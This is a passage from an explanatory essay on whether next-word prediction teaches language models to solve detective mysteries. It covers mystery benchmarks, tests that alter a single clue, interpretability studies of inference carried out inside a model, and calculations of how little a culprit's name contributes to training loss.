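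The wording of the question may explain many of the wrong names. Zou and Xu asked which characters were "homicide participants", but the second story also revisits the earlier death of a man called Uncle Six. Two of the three people the models kept naming, the father and Director Huang, are among the correct answers for the first story, which seems to concern that death. A model that answered about both deaths would lose marks for naming those two. Zou and Xu acknowledge that some models discussed both cases.

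The first story has a similar difficulty. One of its three participants is the narrator, and no model named him in 30 attempts. Unlike the narrator of *Ackroyd*, he helps to cause the death without knowing it. Some models described his part in their explanations, and one called him an innocent tool, so these models had noticed his role but disagreed about the meaning of "participant".

Thousands of people have played the two stories online, but Zou and Xu have not yet published the players' scores. If people accuse the same three characters as the models did, the result will reflect the story and the question more than the models. For now, the pilot is good evidence that a skilled author can mislead eight models in the same direction, though it gives little indication of how often this happens.

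### How well current models do

The best current models solve most short mysteries they have not seen before when the clues are enough to determine the answer, and they do this better than most people. GPT-5 outscored all five students in 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Models still make mistakes, and a well-disguised plot can mislead several of them in the same way. No comparable figure seems to exist for full-length novels published after a model's training.

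The best recent figures are for puzzles that are less like detective stories. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) wrote a program that hides a logic puzzle in a set of letters, receipts and notes. The solver might read in one document that the watch rotation is 4 whenever a crate bears Halden's mark, and in another that the crate was signed out under Halden. The solver has to work out every hidden fact and then take the action the documents require.

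The program proves that each of these puzzles has exactly one solution, so the clues determine the answer. It also checks that removing any single clue would allow a second solution, so no clue is redundant. Because the program can keep generating new puzzles, models can't have memorised them.

GPT-6 Astra got everything right in 80% of 600 attempts, or 88% excluding the 50 that failed for technical reasons. GPT-6 Sol did so in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in only 40%. But Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for recovering individual facts, so it often came close without getting the whole puzzle right. Eisner has no human scores for comparison, and its puzzles contain no motives or lying witnesses. The results show that the best models can combine scattered clues in a new text, which is one important part of solving a mystery.

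*AbductionBench* (2026) describes an attempt by GPT-5.6 Luna at a 5 Minute Mystery puzzle called "Department Store Murder", which has four suspects and a detailed timeline. The model produced useful reasoning but failed at the final elimination and accused the wrong person, even though its instructions warned that the obvious reading of these puzzles is usually wrong. This single failure doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

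A much harder puzzle is *Cain's Jawbone*, a 1934 book by the crossword compiler Edward Mathers. Its 100 pages are printed in the wrong order, and the reader has to rearrange them and name six murderers and their victims. The language is deliberately vague, and some characters have misleading names. According to Scientific American's *AI Can’t Solve this Famous Murder Mystery Puzzle* (2023), two people solved it before it went out of print, and four more after a publisher reissued it in 2019.

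Identifying the correct order of the 100 pages takes about 525 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100 factorial), compared with 2.58 bits for identifying one murderer among six suspects. A reader who can interpret the pages can get most of this information from them, but the clues are obscure.

In December 2022, the data science company Zindi held a competition to put 70 of the pages in order. Contestants started from BERT, an early Google language model, and could train it further on Christie's first novel. The best entry placed 42 pages correctly, and its author, M.G. Ferreira, thought a full solution would need a lot of human help. The contest was small, with a $300 prize and 39 active entrants listed on the page where skaak (2023) posted *How to solve this*, a contestant's note on the approach.

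No AI solution to *Cain's Jawbone* seems to have appeared since then. This is little evidence about current models, which are far more capable than BERT, because nobody appears to have published a serious attempt with one. The competition tested only the page order, so a perfect entry would not have had to name a murderer.

### Changing one clue

The strongest behavioural test is to change a single clue so that a different suspect is guilty, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The Easter egg puzzle is well suited to this, because only one sentence says where Karen hid the golden egg. An editor can move the egg and leave all five children where they are:

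| Where Karen hides the egg | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Behind the oak | Lizzie |
| In the shrubbery | Cole |
| In the rock pile | Rachel |
| In the sand pit | Justin |

A model that has memorized the published solution will answer "Lizzie" every time and get one of the four versions right. A model that always chooses Rachel because she talks about the golden egg will also get one right. The author, style, cast and distractions are the same in every version, so none of them can explain why the answer changes. Someone who guessed at random each time would get all four right about once in 625 tries.

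This test works even on famous stories, because remembering the original solution makes a model more likely to fail on the altered versions. That is a major advantage over changing the characters' names, which leaves the remembered plot intact.

The editor also needs to make changes that should not affect the answer. For example, if Karla warns Lizzie about a wasps' nest in the oak instead of dead branches, Lizzie still has the egg. A model that changes its answer after this edit is responding to an irrelevant detail. People should solve the altered versions too, to confirm that each still has one reasonable answer.

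The method would be easy to apply to the stories Sprague and colleagues generated. In the bungee-jumping case, the program could assign the nunchaku to Ana instead of Mackenzie. Ana would then have the means, the motive and the opportunity, and she would still be cleaning the car. A model that had learned to rule out the suspect with the odd habit would pick the wrong person.

A novel is harder to alter because its clues depend on one another. If Sheppard had no dictaphone, Christie would need another explanation for the voice in the study, and other scenes would have to change too. The more an editor rewrites, the harder it is to tell which change affected the model's answer.

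No published study seems to have run this test on detective stories. Zou and Xu plan to alter key evidence in their mysteries so that the answer changes, but have not yet done so. They note that Gardner and colleagues used similar small edits in other language tests in 2020. *Com²* (2025) comes fairly close by turning detective stories into multiple-choice questions about what would follow if something were different. But these questions draw attention to the change, whereas a reader of an altered story has to notice the relevant fact unaided. Eisner's program removes clues to check its puzzles, but he does not report how models answer the incomplete versions.

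The test could also measure the probability of the next word, which is what Sutskever's example is about. A researcher could give a base model each version of the egg story without the explanation, add the words "The child with the golden egg is", and check its prediction for the next word without letting it write any reasoning first. If the probability of "Lizzie" fell from 80% to 5% when the egg moved to the sand pit, the surprisal of her name would rise by 4 bits. The probability of "Justin" should rise too. If both probabilities barely moved, the model would not be using the hiding place to predict the name, even if it gave the right answer to the original puzzle.

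## What a model computes before it writes the name

In Sutskever's example, a base model gives a probability to one word. Most tests on mysteries instead put a question to an assistant, which may write out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning can change the results a lot. On the 5 Minute Mystery puzzles, GPT-4 barely beat chance when it had to answer at once, and did better when it wrote out its reasoning first. So a model that can solve a mystery by writing out its reasoning might still give the murderer's name a low probability on the last page.

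### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (Llama 3 70B has 80). The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. At the bottom of the stack, this list reflects little more than the token itself. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step processes the result. At the top, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token, which completes a single pass through the stack.

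Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* that every token gets the same amount of computation. The murderer's name therefore gets no more layers than a comma. A step of an inference that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. A longer book doesn't raise the limit, because anything a layer uses from earlier tokens must have been computed in lower layers.

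A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes "so Sheppard has ten minutes to explain", those words become input to the first layer, and later passes can start from that conclusion.

Even without written reasoning, a model can do some of the work before the reveal. When it reads that Sheppard passed the gates at nine, it can compare this with the time he left the study and store the result at that point in the text. Attention can retrieve the result hundreds of pages later. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, the model has 100,000 places to do this.

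Wu and colleagues tested whether models prepare in this way by distinguishing two possibilities. In "pre-caching", a model computes something useless for the next token because it will help with a later one. In the "breadcrumbs" case, what helps with the next token also happens to help later. The researchers trained some models so that errors on later tokens could not change how the model processed earlier ones. If pre-caching mattered, these models should have predicted much worse than models trained normally. The researchers found little sign of pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 (2019), but more in larger ones.

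*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a later test on Google's Gemma 2. The parts of the model's internal state most attributable to pre-caching helped less than other parts in predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about much later steps.

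Breadcrumbs may be enough for a mystery. If Sheppard has something to hide, that affects how he answers Poirot on the next page, so a model that infers it can predict his answers better long before the reveal. But none of these experiments tests a gap nearly as long as the one between a clue and the culprit's name in a novel.

### When the detective explains first

As Poirot's speech in *Ackroyd* showed, a detective who explains the solution before naming the murderer makes the name easy to predict. A model that had already solved the case would still predict better, but mostly during the explanation. Suppose Poirot is about to say that the murderer carried a container "such as a black bag". The last two words have a probability of 30% if the doctor did it and 1% if anyone else did (invented figures). One model already puts 84% on Sheppard, like the careful reader of the clues, and another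 still puts 4% on him. Their losses in bits are:

| | 84% on Sheppard | 4% on Sheppard |
|---|---|---|
| "black bag" | 1.98 | 5.53 |
| Sheppard's name afterwards | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Total | 1.99 | 6.38 |

The first model's total advantage is 4.39 bits, the same as if Poirot had named Sheppard without mentioning the bag. But about four-fifths of it now comes from predicting "black bag". With a longer explanation before the name, almost none of it would come from predicting the name.

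Measuring only the surprisal of the name misses this. One could add up the loss over the whole explanation, but that includes many words unrelated to who did it. It is simpler to stop the text before the explanation begins and check how well the model predicts the name there. In books where the detective names the murderer before explaining, the surprisal of the name is a fair test.

### Inferring a fact the text leaves out

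To name a culprit in a single pass, a model has to infer something the text doesn't state and then use it to predict a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) showed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this on a small scale.

The researchers trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Each feature tends to be active for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed or strengthened features in the original and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

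One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude completed it with "Austin", and the graph showed intermediate features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it used the unstated fact that Dallas is in Texas. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so one answer can depend on both an inference and a learned association. A model could likewise use both inference from the clues and a learned association to name a murderer.

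A medical case comes closer to a mystery. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. It asks which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never names preeclampsia, but features for it were active in the model, along with features for another possible diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis.

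The pregnancy contributed far more to the preeclampsia features than the other findings did. That is reasonable, since only pregnant women and new mothers get preeclampsia, but it means the model hardly had to weigh many small clues against one another. This was also a textbook case, with symptoms that medical writing repeatedly links to preeclampsia, whereas a new mystery is the only text that connects its clues to its culprit.

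Lindsey and colleagues also found the model preparing a word well before writing it. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a rhyme word of their own at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

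Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one model to describe Claude's internal state in words and a second to turn the description back into numbers. Then they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description and fed the resulting change in the numbers back into Claude. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

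These experiments show that a model can represent a candidate for a later word, and that this candidate can affect the words before it. However, a model writing a poem chooses the ending itself, while a model reading a mystery has to infer an ending the author has already chosen.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't explain why the model's attention goes where it does. This is a serious gap for mysteries, because the model uses attention to connect a clue in chapter 4 with a name in chapter 25.

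### How many steps fit into a pass

A 2026 study by Anthropic researchers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures silent inference more systematically in newer models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then see which words' patterns were active at any stage, and swap one for another.

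In a model given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping it for the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unstated fact for another produced the answer that matched the new fact 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A model can also follow longer chains. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers, so the model worked through two intermediate results in a single pass. The mysteries that Sprague and colleagues generated take about ten steps on average, although a model can do some of those steps while it is still reading.

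The researchers removed the ten strongest of these patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the most extreme version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to almost zero. Most predictions in ordinary text changed much less, and those that did change often depended on an unstated fact about the passage, such as the historical setting of a speech. Removing the patterns also harmed the model's arithmetic much less when it could write out the steps.

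Most of these results concern assistants, but *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the patterns are already present in the base model, where they mostly track what the model needs to predict upcoming text. This supports Sutskever's idea that training on prediction can produce inference. It gives less support to the claim that lower loss in general means more understanding, since most predictions barely depend on this kind of inference.

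### Keeping track of who knows what

Detective stories also require readers to remember what each character knows. In *Ackroyd*, the murderer must have known about the dictaphone. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler version of this problem in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*.

In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, and neither sees what the other does. Suppose Bob fills his with beer and Carla fills hers with coffee. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her own container, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in Bob's.

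Prakash and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 70B finds the answer in two stages. As it reads, it records whether each person, container and drink came first or second, and stores the person's and container's places alongside the drink. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their places to retrieve "second drink". It then looks up what the second drink was. The researchers call this kind of retrieval a lookback.

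To test the idea, they ran the model on two stories and copied its internal state just before the answer from one run into the other. In the second story, Carla comes first and pours tea. The result depended on the layer:

| State copied from the tea story | Answer to the coffee story |
|---|---|
| None | Coffee |
| Layers 34 to 52 | Beer |
| Above layer 56 | Tea |

Copying the state from the upper layers produces "tea" because the model has already found its answer by then. Copying it from the middle layers produces "beer", which is more revealing because it is the wrong answer to both stories. The middle-layer state encoded only "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. A simple association between Carla and a drink would not give this result.

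When a story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model needs another lookup to attribute her knowledge to Bob. In a story where one character can't see the other, the model answered "unknown". Its answer changed to the drink when its internal state for the sentence about visibility was replaced with the state from a story where the character can see the other.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models work this way because the question comes after the text and can't be predicted, so it is useful to store facts where the model can retrieve them. A mystery reader is in much the same position. The church clock time that Sheppard mentions matters little until Poirot asks how long the walk takes.

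The stories were simple, though, with two characters, two containers and nearly identical wording. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds, not how often. The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models and a second set of stories, but all the models were assistants and had instructions on when to answer "unknown". The characters were also ignorant of some facts but did not lie, whereas the narrator of *Ackroyd* has a reason to mislead everyone.

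### Looking for the culprit inside the model

No published study seems to have looked for an internal representation of the culprit in a model reading a mystery. Wagner and colleagues tracked a model's suspicions through a story by prompting the model to state a probability for each suspect. This method measures only the model's answers, and the prompt may trigger reasoning that wouldn't happen in ordinary prediction.

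The closest work is about stories in general. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features in three base models that are more active the more a passage reads like a story. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 1,211, about 0.1% of those they examined. When they switched these features off, the model's loss rose more on more story-like passages (a correlation of 0.84). When they switched off the same number of random features, the correlation was only 0.04.

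Switching off the story features also made the model worse at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story, without harming its answers to science questions as much. So some of what a base model uses to predict stories is specific to stories. But the features respond to things like characters' experiences and the order of events in passages of about 100 words, so this doesn't show that a model keeps a running list of suspects.

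Researchers could use existing methods to search for a representation of the culprit. In the Easter egg puzzle, moving the egg from the oak to the sand pit changes the culprit from Lizzie to Justin. Researchers could record a base model's internal state at the end of each version, before any explanation, and look for a difference that also appears in other altered mysteries. If copying that difference from one version to the other changed the predicted name, the model would be using it. They would also need stories in which the most suspicious character is innocent, as is often the case in detective fiction, because otherwise they might find a representation of who looks guilty.

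### Predicting the next few pages

Other researchers have tested how well models predict what happens next in a novel, without examining their internal computations. In January 2024, the literary scholar Ted Underwood described such a test of GPT-3.5 in a blog post (Underwood, *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?*). The model read a novel about 900 words at a time, along with a recap of earlier events. It summarised each passage and predicted what would happen in the next one. A program then measured how much each prediction differed in meaning from the model's later summary of that next passage.

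Underwood made his own predictions for 51 passages from two novels he didn't know, one of them a mystery called *Murder is Dangerous*. He and the model tended to go wrong in the same places, with a moderate correlation of 0.41, which means that variation in one's accuracy accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other's. He also checked 25 novels for signs that the model did better on books it had memorised and found none, although he considers the sample too small to settle the matter.

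In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, which was serialised in a magazine, the model's predictions were worse at the ends of instalments, where Conan Doyle wanted readers to wonder what came next, than at other chapter breaks. The first instalment ends when the doctor reveals that the footprints near the body belonged to a gigantic hound. But Underwood chose this novel because it showed the pattern, which didn't appear in all seven serialised novels he examined.

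Underwood himself raises the main limitation for Sutskever's argument. When readers talk about surprise in a novel, they often mean the answer to a question that spans the whole book, such as who the murderer is. A model can be good at predicting the next three pages without being able to predict that answer. The test also allowed only one prediction each time, so a model with two equally good candidates had to leave one out.

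### Rewarding reasoning that makes the next chapter likelier

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) combines written reasoning with next-word prediction. Its aim is to make a model write better stories, but its method is also the most direct attempt so far to use story prediction to teach reasoning. The model reasons in writing about a novel and produces a plan for the next chapter. It receives a reward if the plan makes the real chapter easier to predict.

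The study used 30 books published in or after 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them. The books averaged 139,000 tokens. Twenty-two books (1,004 chapters) were for training, four were for checking progress, and four (181 chapters) were for the final test. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small assistant model from China.

An untrained copy of the model scores each plan. It calculates the perplexity of the author's actual chapter twice, with the plan and without it:

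improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100

The improvement is a percentage, and determines the reward:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The model writes several plans for each chapter, and training makes the kind of reasoning behind the better ones more common. The novelist's own words are the standard, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning is good.

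On the test books, plans from the trained model helped more than plans from the untrained one in all four genres:

| Genre | Improvement before training (%) | Improvement after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 |

The percentages are small, but they are averages over every token. An improvement of 1.68% saves about 0.024 bits per token, or roughly 73 bits over a chapter of 3,000 tokens. Predicting one name correctly could not save that much, so the plans must have helped with many other words.

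Gurung and Lapata also had the model write its own version of the chapter from each plan, and asked people who work in creative writing to compare the results. They estimate that readers would prefer a chapter based on the trained model's plan to one written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to one based on the untrained model's plan 64.7% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons. Plans that improved prediction more tended to produce chapters that people liked better, but the correlation was modest (0.33).

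Training the model directly on the text of the chapters worked much worse. The model overfitted to the few books available and wrote repetitive prose. This result is weak evidence about base models, which train on far more text, but it shows that rewarding prediction can have very different effects depending on whether the model can reason first.

The experiment doesn't test whether the model can work out who did it. The researchers gave the model a synopsis of the coming chapter, about 7% as long as the chapter, and an outline of the whole book, which may give away the ending. They also left out the last chapters of each book, where a mystery normally reveals the murderer. The model mostly had to work out how events would unfold, given a rough idea of what they were.

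The same reward could apply to the last chapters of new mysteries, without the outline or the synopsis. But naming the murderer would earn little. Suppose a plan raises the probability of the culprit's name from one in six to 90% and changes no other prediction. In a chapter of 3,000 tokens, that lowers perplexity by 0.056%, just enough for the lowest reward. In a chapter of more than about 3,400 tokens, the improvement is too small to earn any reward.

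## One name among a hundred thousand tokens

In Gurung and Lapata's experiment, predicting the name correctly would have added almost nothing to the reward for a 3,000-token chapter. The name counts for even less in training a base model, which learns from whole books and much else. Training rewards a model for naming the culprit, as Sutskever's argument requires, but the reward may be too small to teach it much.

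### The size of the reward

Take a novel of 100,000 tokens with six suspects. Going from a blind guess to certainty saves 2.58 bits on the culprit's name. Averaged over the book, that is:

2.58 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000026 bits per token

If the average loss is 3 bits per token, the total loss over the novel is 300,000 bits, and identifying the murderer reduces it by about one part in 116,000. A model can get nearly the same reduction from three occurrences of "to-day" by learning that the author hyphenates the word, since raising the probability of the hyphen from 50% to 90% reduces the loss by 0.85 bits each time.

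The share is far smaller in a full training set. Suppose the set has 10 trillion tokens and includes 10,000 detective novels (invented figures). Then one token in a billion is a culprit's name at the reveal, and predicting every such name correctly lowers the total loss by about one part in 1.2 billion.

Training corrects bad predictions more strongly than good ones, so a token that contributes little to the total loss can still have a substantial effect on the model. If the model gives the right token a probability p, the correction to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.83 for a name given a one-in-six chance and 0.01 for an easy token given 99%, so the correction for the name is about 80 times as strong.

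However, the training program averages the corrections over a large batch of tokens, often millions, before it adjusts the model. With one reveal per billion tokens, most batches contain none. Much of the correction from any one novel also applies only to that book. For example, it makes "Sheppard" more likely after Poirot's speech. Only the part that helps with other mysteries can build up into a general skill.

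### Clues the model cannot see

Training doesn't reward a model for using a clue outside the text it sees at once. Sutskever told Clearer Thinking in 2022 that GPT-3 took in about 2,000 words, and that earlier recurrent networks never processed more than a hundred. At the reveal in *Ackroyd*, 2,000 words would cover part of Poirot's closing speech, but the ten-minute walk is more than 20 chapters earlier. A model with this limit can learn to match the detective's description to a character, but not to solve the case from the clues.

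Many current models can take in a whole novel, but developers may have trained them mostly on shorter pieces. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a piece ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and developers often save long pieces for a late stage of training. If they cut a 100,000-token novel into pieces of 8,000 tokens, the reveal falls in the last of 13 pieces, and the model can't use clues from the other 12 to predict the name.

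Short mysteries avoid this problem, and the culprit's name also makes up more of the text. A five-minute puzzle of 1,200 words is about 1,600 tokens. With five suspects, predicting the right name saves 2.32 bits, or 0.0015 bits per token, which is 56 times the figure for the novel. A model could learn to weigh clues on such puzzles and then apply the skill to novels. But GPT-4 barely beat chance on such puzzles when it didn't write out its reasoning, so whatever reward it had received for this kind of inference had not taught it to solve them that way.

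### Are the last bits the deepest?

A small saving may still take a lot of understanding. The writer known as Gwern made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. It describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character:

| What the model has learned | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
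| Which words occur together | Just under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

People can predict text to about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that "the last bits are deepest" because the remaining gap contains everything the model still misses, including cause and effect, common sense and what other people are thinking.

Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand gendered pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds only 0.014 bits per character, although no human reader would miss it. Later mistakes are rarer still. When a model calls someone alive and ten sentences later calls the same person dead, Gwern estimates that the mistake adds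 less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

He compares this with the decisions people make. Most are things nearly everybody can do, like picking up a mug or walking down the stairs. But one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison, so a small average improvement matters a great deal if it affects choices like that one.

The argument shows that a skill worth little per token isn't necessarily trivial, but not that training will teach it. Pronouns come up every few sentences, while a novel normally reveals its murderer once. At four characters per token, the murderer's name is worth about 0.0000065 bits per character, roughly 2,000 times less than Janelle's pronoun.

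Reducing the last bits of a model's loss doesn't always require deep understanding either. The number on a suspect's railway ticket is as rare as the murderer's name and may be harder to predict, but remembering it wouldn't show that a model understands the story. A model can keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning obscure facts and authors' habits.

Gwern had similar doubts. He calls the argument logically impeccable but says it had never convinced him, because it felt too much like a magic trick. Learning to reason this way might take more text than exists, or the model might use all its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed his mind, because it had gained striking new abilities over GPT-2 from little more than greater size and more data.

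He estimated that the loss had roughly halved between the two models, from 3.3 to 1.73. But the first figure is in bits, and the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter, and the two figures also come from different texts. If anything, this correction helps his argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

### Other words that depend on the culprit

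The murderer's identity affects many words besides the name. The murderer may avoid certain questions, and the reveal leads to a confession, an arrest and other characters' reactions. A model that identifies the culprit early might save bits on all of these words.

For a perfect predictor, though, the total has a strict limit. Let x be the whole text and k the culprit. By Bayes' rule:

P(x | k) ÷ P(x) = P(k | x) ÷ P(k)

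The left side compares two perfect predictors, one given the culprit's name before page one and one that has to infer it. If each of the six suspects starts with one chance in six, the right side can't be more than 6. Knowing the culprit in advance therefore saves at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, over the whole book, however many words depend on it. Any bits it saves on earlier words reduce what it can save on the name, as with Poirot's "black bag".

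An imperfect model can lose much more, because it can repeat the same mistake. Suppose the clues have already established that the doctor is guilty, and 20 later phrases each have a probability of 20% if he is guilty and 10% if he is innocent. A model that keeps track of the evidence loses 2.32 bits on each phrase. A model that resets the doctor's probability of guilt to one in six before each phrase gives the phrase a probability of 11.7% and loses 3.10 bits. Over the 20 phrases, the difference is 15.6 bits, six times the loss on the name.

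This makes the reward larger, but the invented figures are probably generous. Before the reveal, a good mystery writer chooses phrases that would suit an innocent character almost as well, so knowing who is guilty hardly helps to predict them. After the reveal it can help a lot, but by then the book has named the murderer, so the model doesn't need to deduce the name. Even counting all 20 phrases and the name, knowing the culprit reduces the model's total loss on the novel by about one part in 16,500.

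### Inferences that other texts also need

A model can learn detective work from text other than detective stories. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose team at Google built next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, describes how much predictions vary in difficulty in *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025). Some are trivial, such as the word after "Humpty". Others require arithmetic, such as the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies, or an understanding of people. In one example, Jen hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, and the reader has to predict what her friends decide to do, which depends on what they think Jen is feeling.

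Agüera y Arcas grants that easy predictions are more common, but says that the hard ones "come up often too". Otherwise, he argues, people could let autocomplete write all their emails, and there would be no point in sending them. The argument shows that much of what people write is hard to predict, but not that better reasoning would predict it. If a friend writes to suggest a restaurant, the reader may be unable to predict its name because the friend has only just chosen it.

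He has better evidence in LaMDA, a Google language model from 2021. It worked by predicting the next word, and it could hold an interesting conversation and pass several aptitude tests. Most AI researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, had thought this would need something extra in the code. Ordinary text must therefore have contained enough difficult predictions to teach LaMDA some general abilities, although he doesn't count those predictions.

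To suspect Sheppard, a reader subtracts one clock time from another, keeps track of who knew about the dictaphone and asks who gains from an early discovery of the body. Timetables, medical case histories, court judgments and discussions of software faults require the same kinds of inference. If one of these skills saves 1 bit in every 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, it saves about 40 times as much per token as knowing the murderer's name does in a novel, and it is useful in far more texts.

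The best reply to the objection that the name is too rare is that a model may have most of the skills it needs before it reads its first mystery. But combining them over 20 chapters, while the author tries to mislead the reader, is a rarer task, and a model with all the separate skills could still do it badly.

### A sliver of loss too small to reach

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that models would reach the valuable part of the loss in any reasonable time. The post, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), divides the optimists' argument into four steps:

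1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by using more computing power and data.
2. The loss might continue to fall until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Most of the abilities we care about might be in the very last sliver of loss, so small that an ordinary test set couldn't distinguish it from sampling noise. A model could then improve for decades without reaching them.

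The culprit's name can have a very small effect on a model's average loss. Suppose surprisal varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 3 bits. To measure average loss to within 0.000026 bits with 95% confidence, a researcher would need over 50 billion tokens, or about half a million novels. Comparing two models on the same books would take far fewer, because most of the noise would cancel out. Looking only at the names would be easier still.

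nostalgebraist's evidence was that GPT-3 had not clearly become smarter. Given up to about 100 solved examples in its prompt, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. The post acknowledges that this might mean the prompts were hiding what GPT-3 could do. It nevertheless predicts that larger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, is not.

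That prediction was wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics, which GPT-3 could not have done. (The post was an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it when it appeared.) Models became much more capable without reaching the limit of perfect prediction, but we can't infer from this that any particular ability improved, including the ability to predict names like the murderer's.

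The post also points out that a text predictor has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as get things right. While the police in *Ackroyd* are looking for Ralph Paton, a model that has identified Sheppard as the culprit still has to predict what people who suspect Paton will say. The correct solution may hardly affect its predictions for much of the book.

### Tokens that need the earlier text

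Researchers can identify which predictions depend on distant text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a model on each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the most recent part. They counted a token as a key token if the full text made it much more probable. A culprit's name would qualify if the model had used a clue from an early chapter to predict it.

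Perplexity on the key tokens closely tracked how well models did on tests with long texts (the correlation was −0.96, negative because lower perplexity is better). Perplexity over all tokens predicted those scores much less well, because key tokens are too scarce to affect the average much. Fang and colleagues also gave key tokens extra weight in further training, which improved the models' scores on long texts. This suggests that the ordinary average doesn't reward the use of distant text strongly enough.

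The study is from 2024, and models have become much better at handling long texts since then, but its method still applies. Its result agrees with Anthropic's finding that most of Claude's predictions in ordinary text barely depend on unstated facts.

### Learning common skills first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's knowledge as a list of separate skills and suggests that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If a skill helps with a fraction f of tokens and saves b bits each time, learning it lowers the average loss by f × b.

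Suppose that the use of skills falls off in a regular way down the list:

frequency of skill number k ∝ k^−(1 + α)

loss still to be removed after n skills ∝ n^−α

The second line matches the smooth curves that developers see when they train larger models. It also implies that progress slows. With α = 0.1, a model has to learn roughly 1,000 times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. A skill that is useful a tenth as often as another is about eight times as far down the list.

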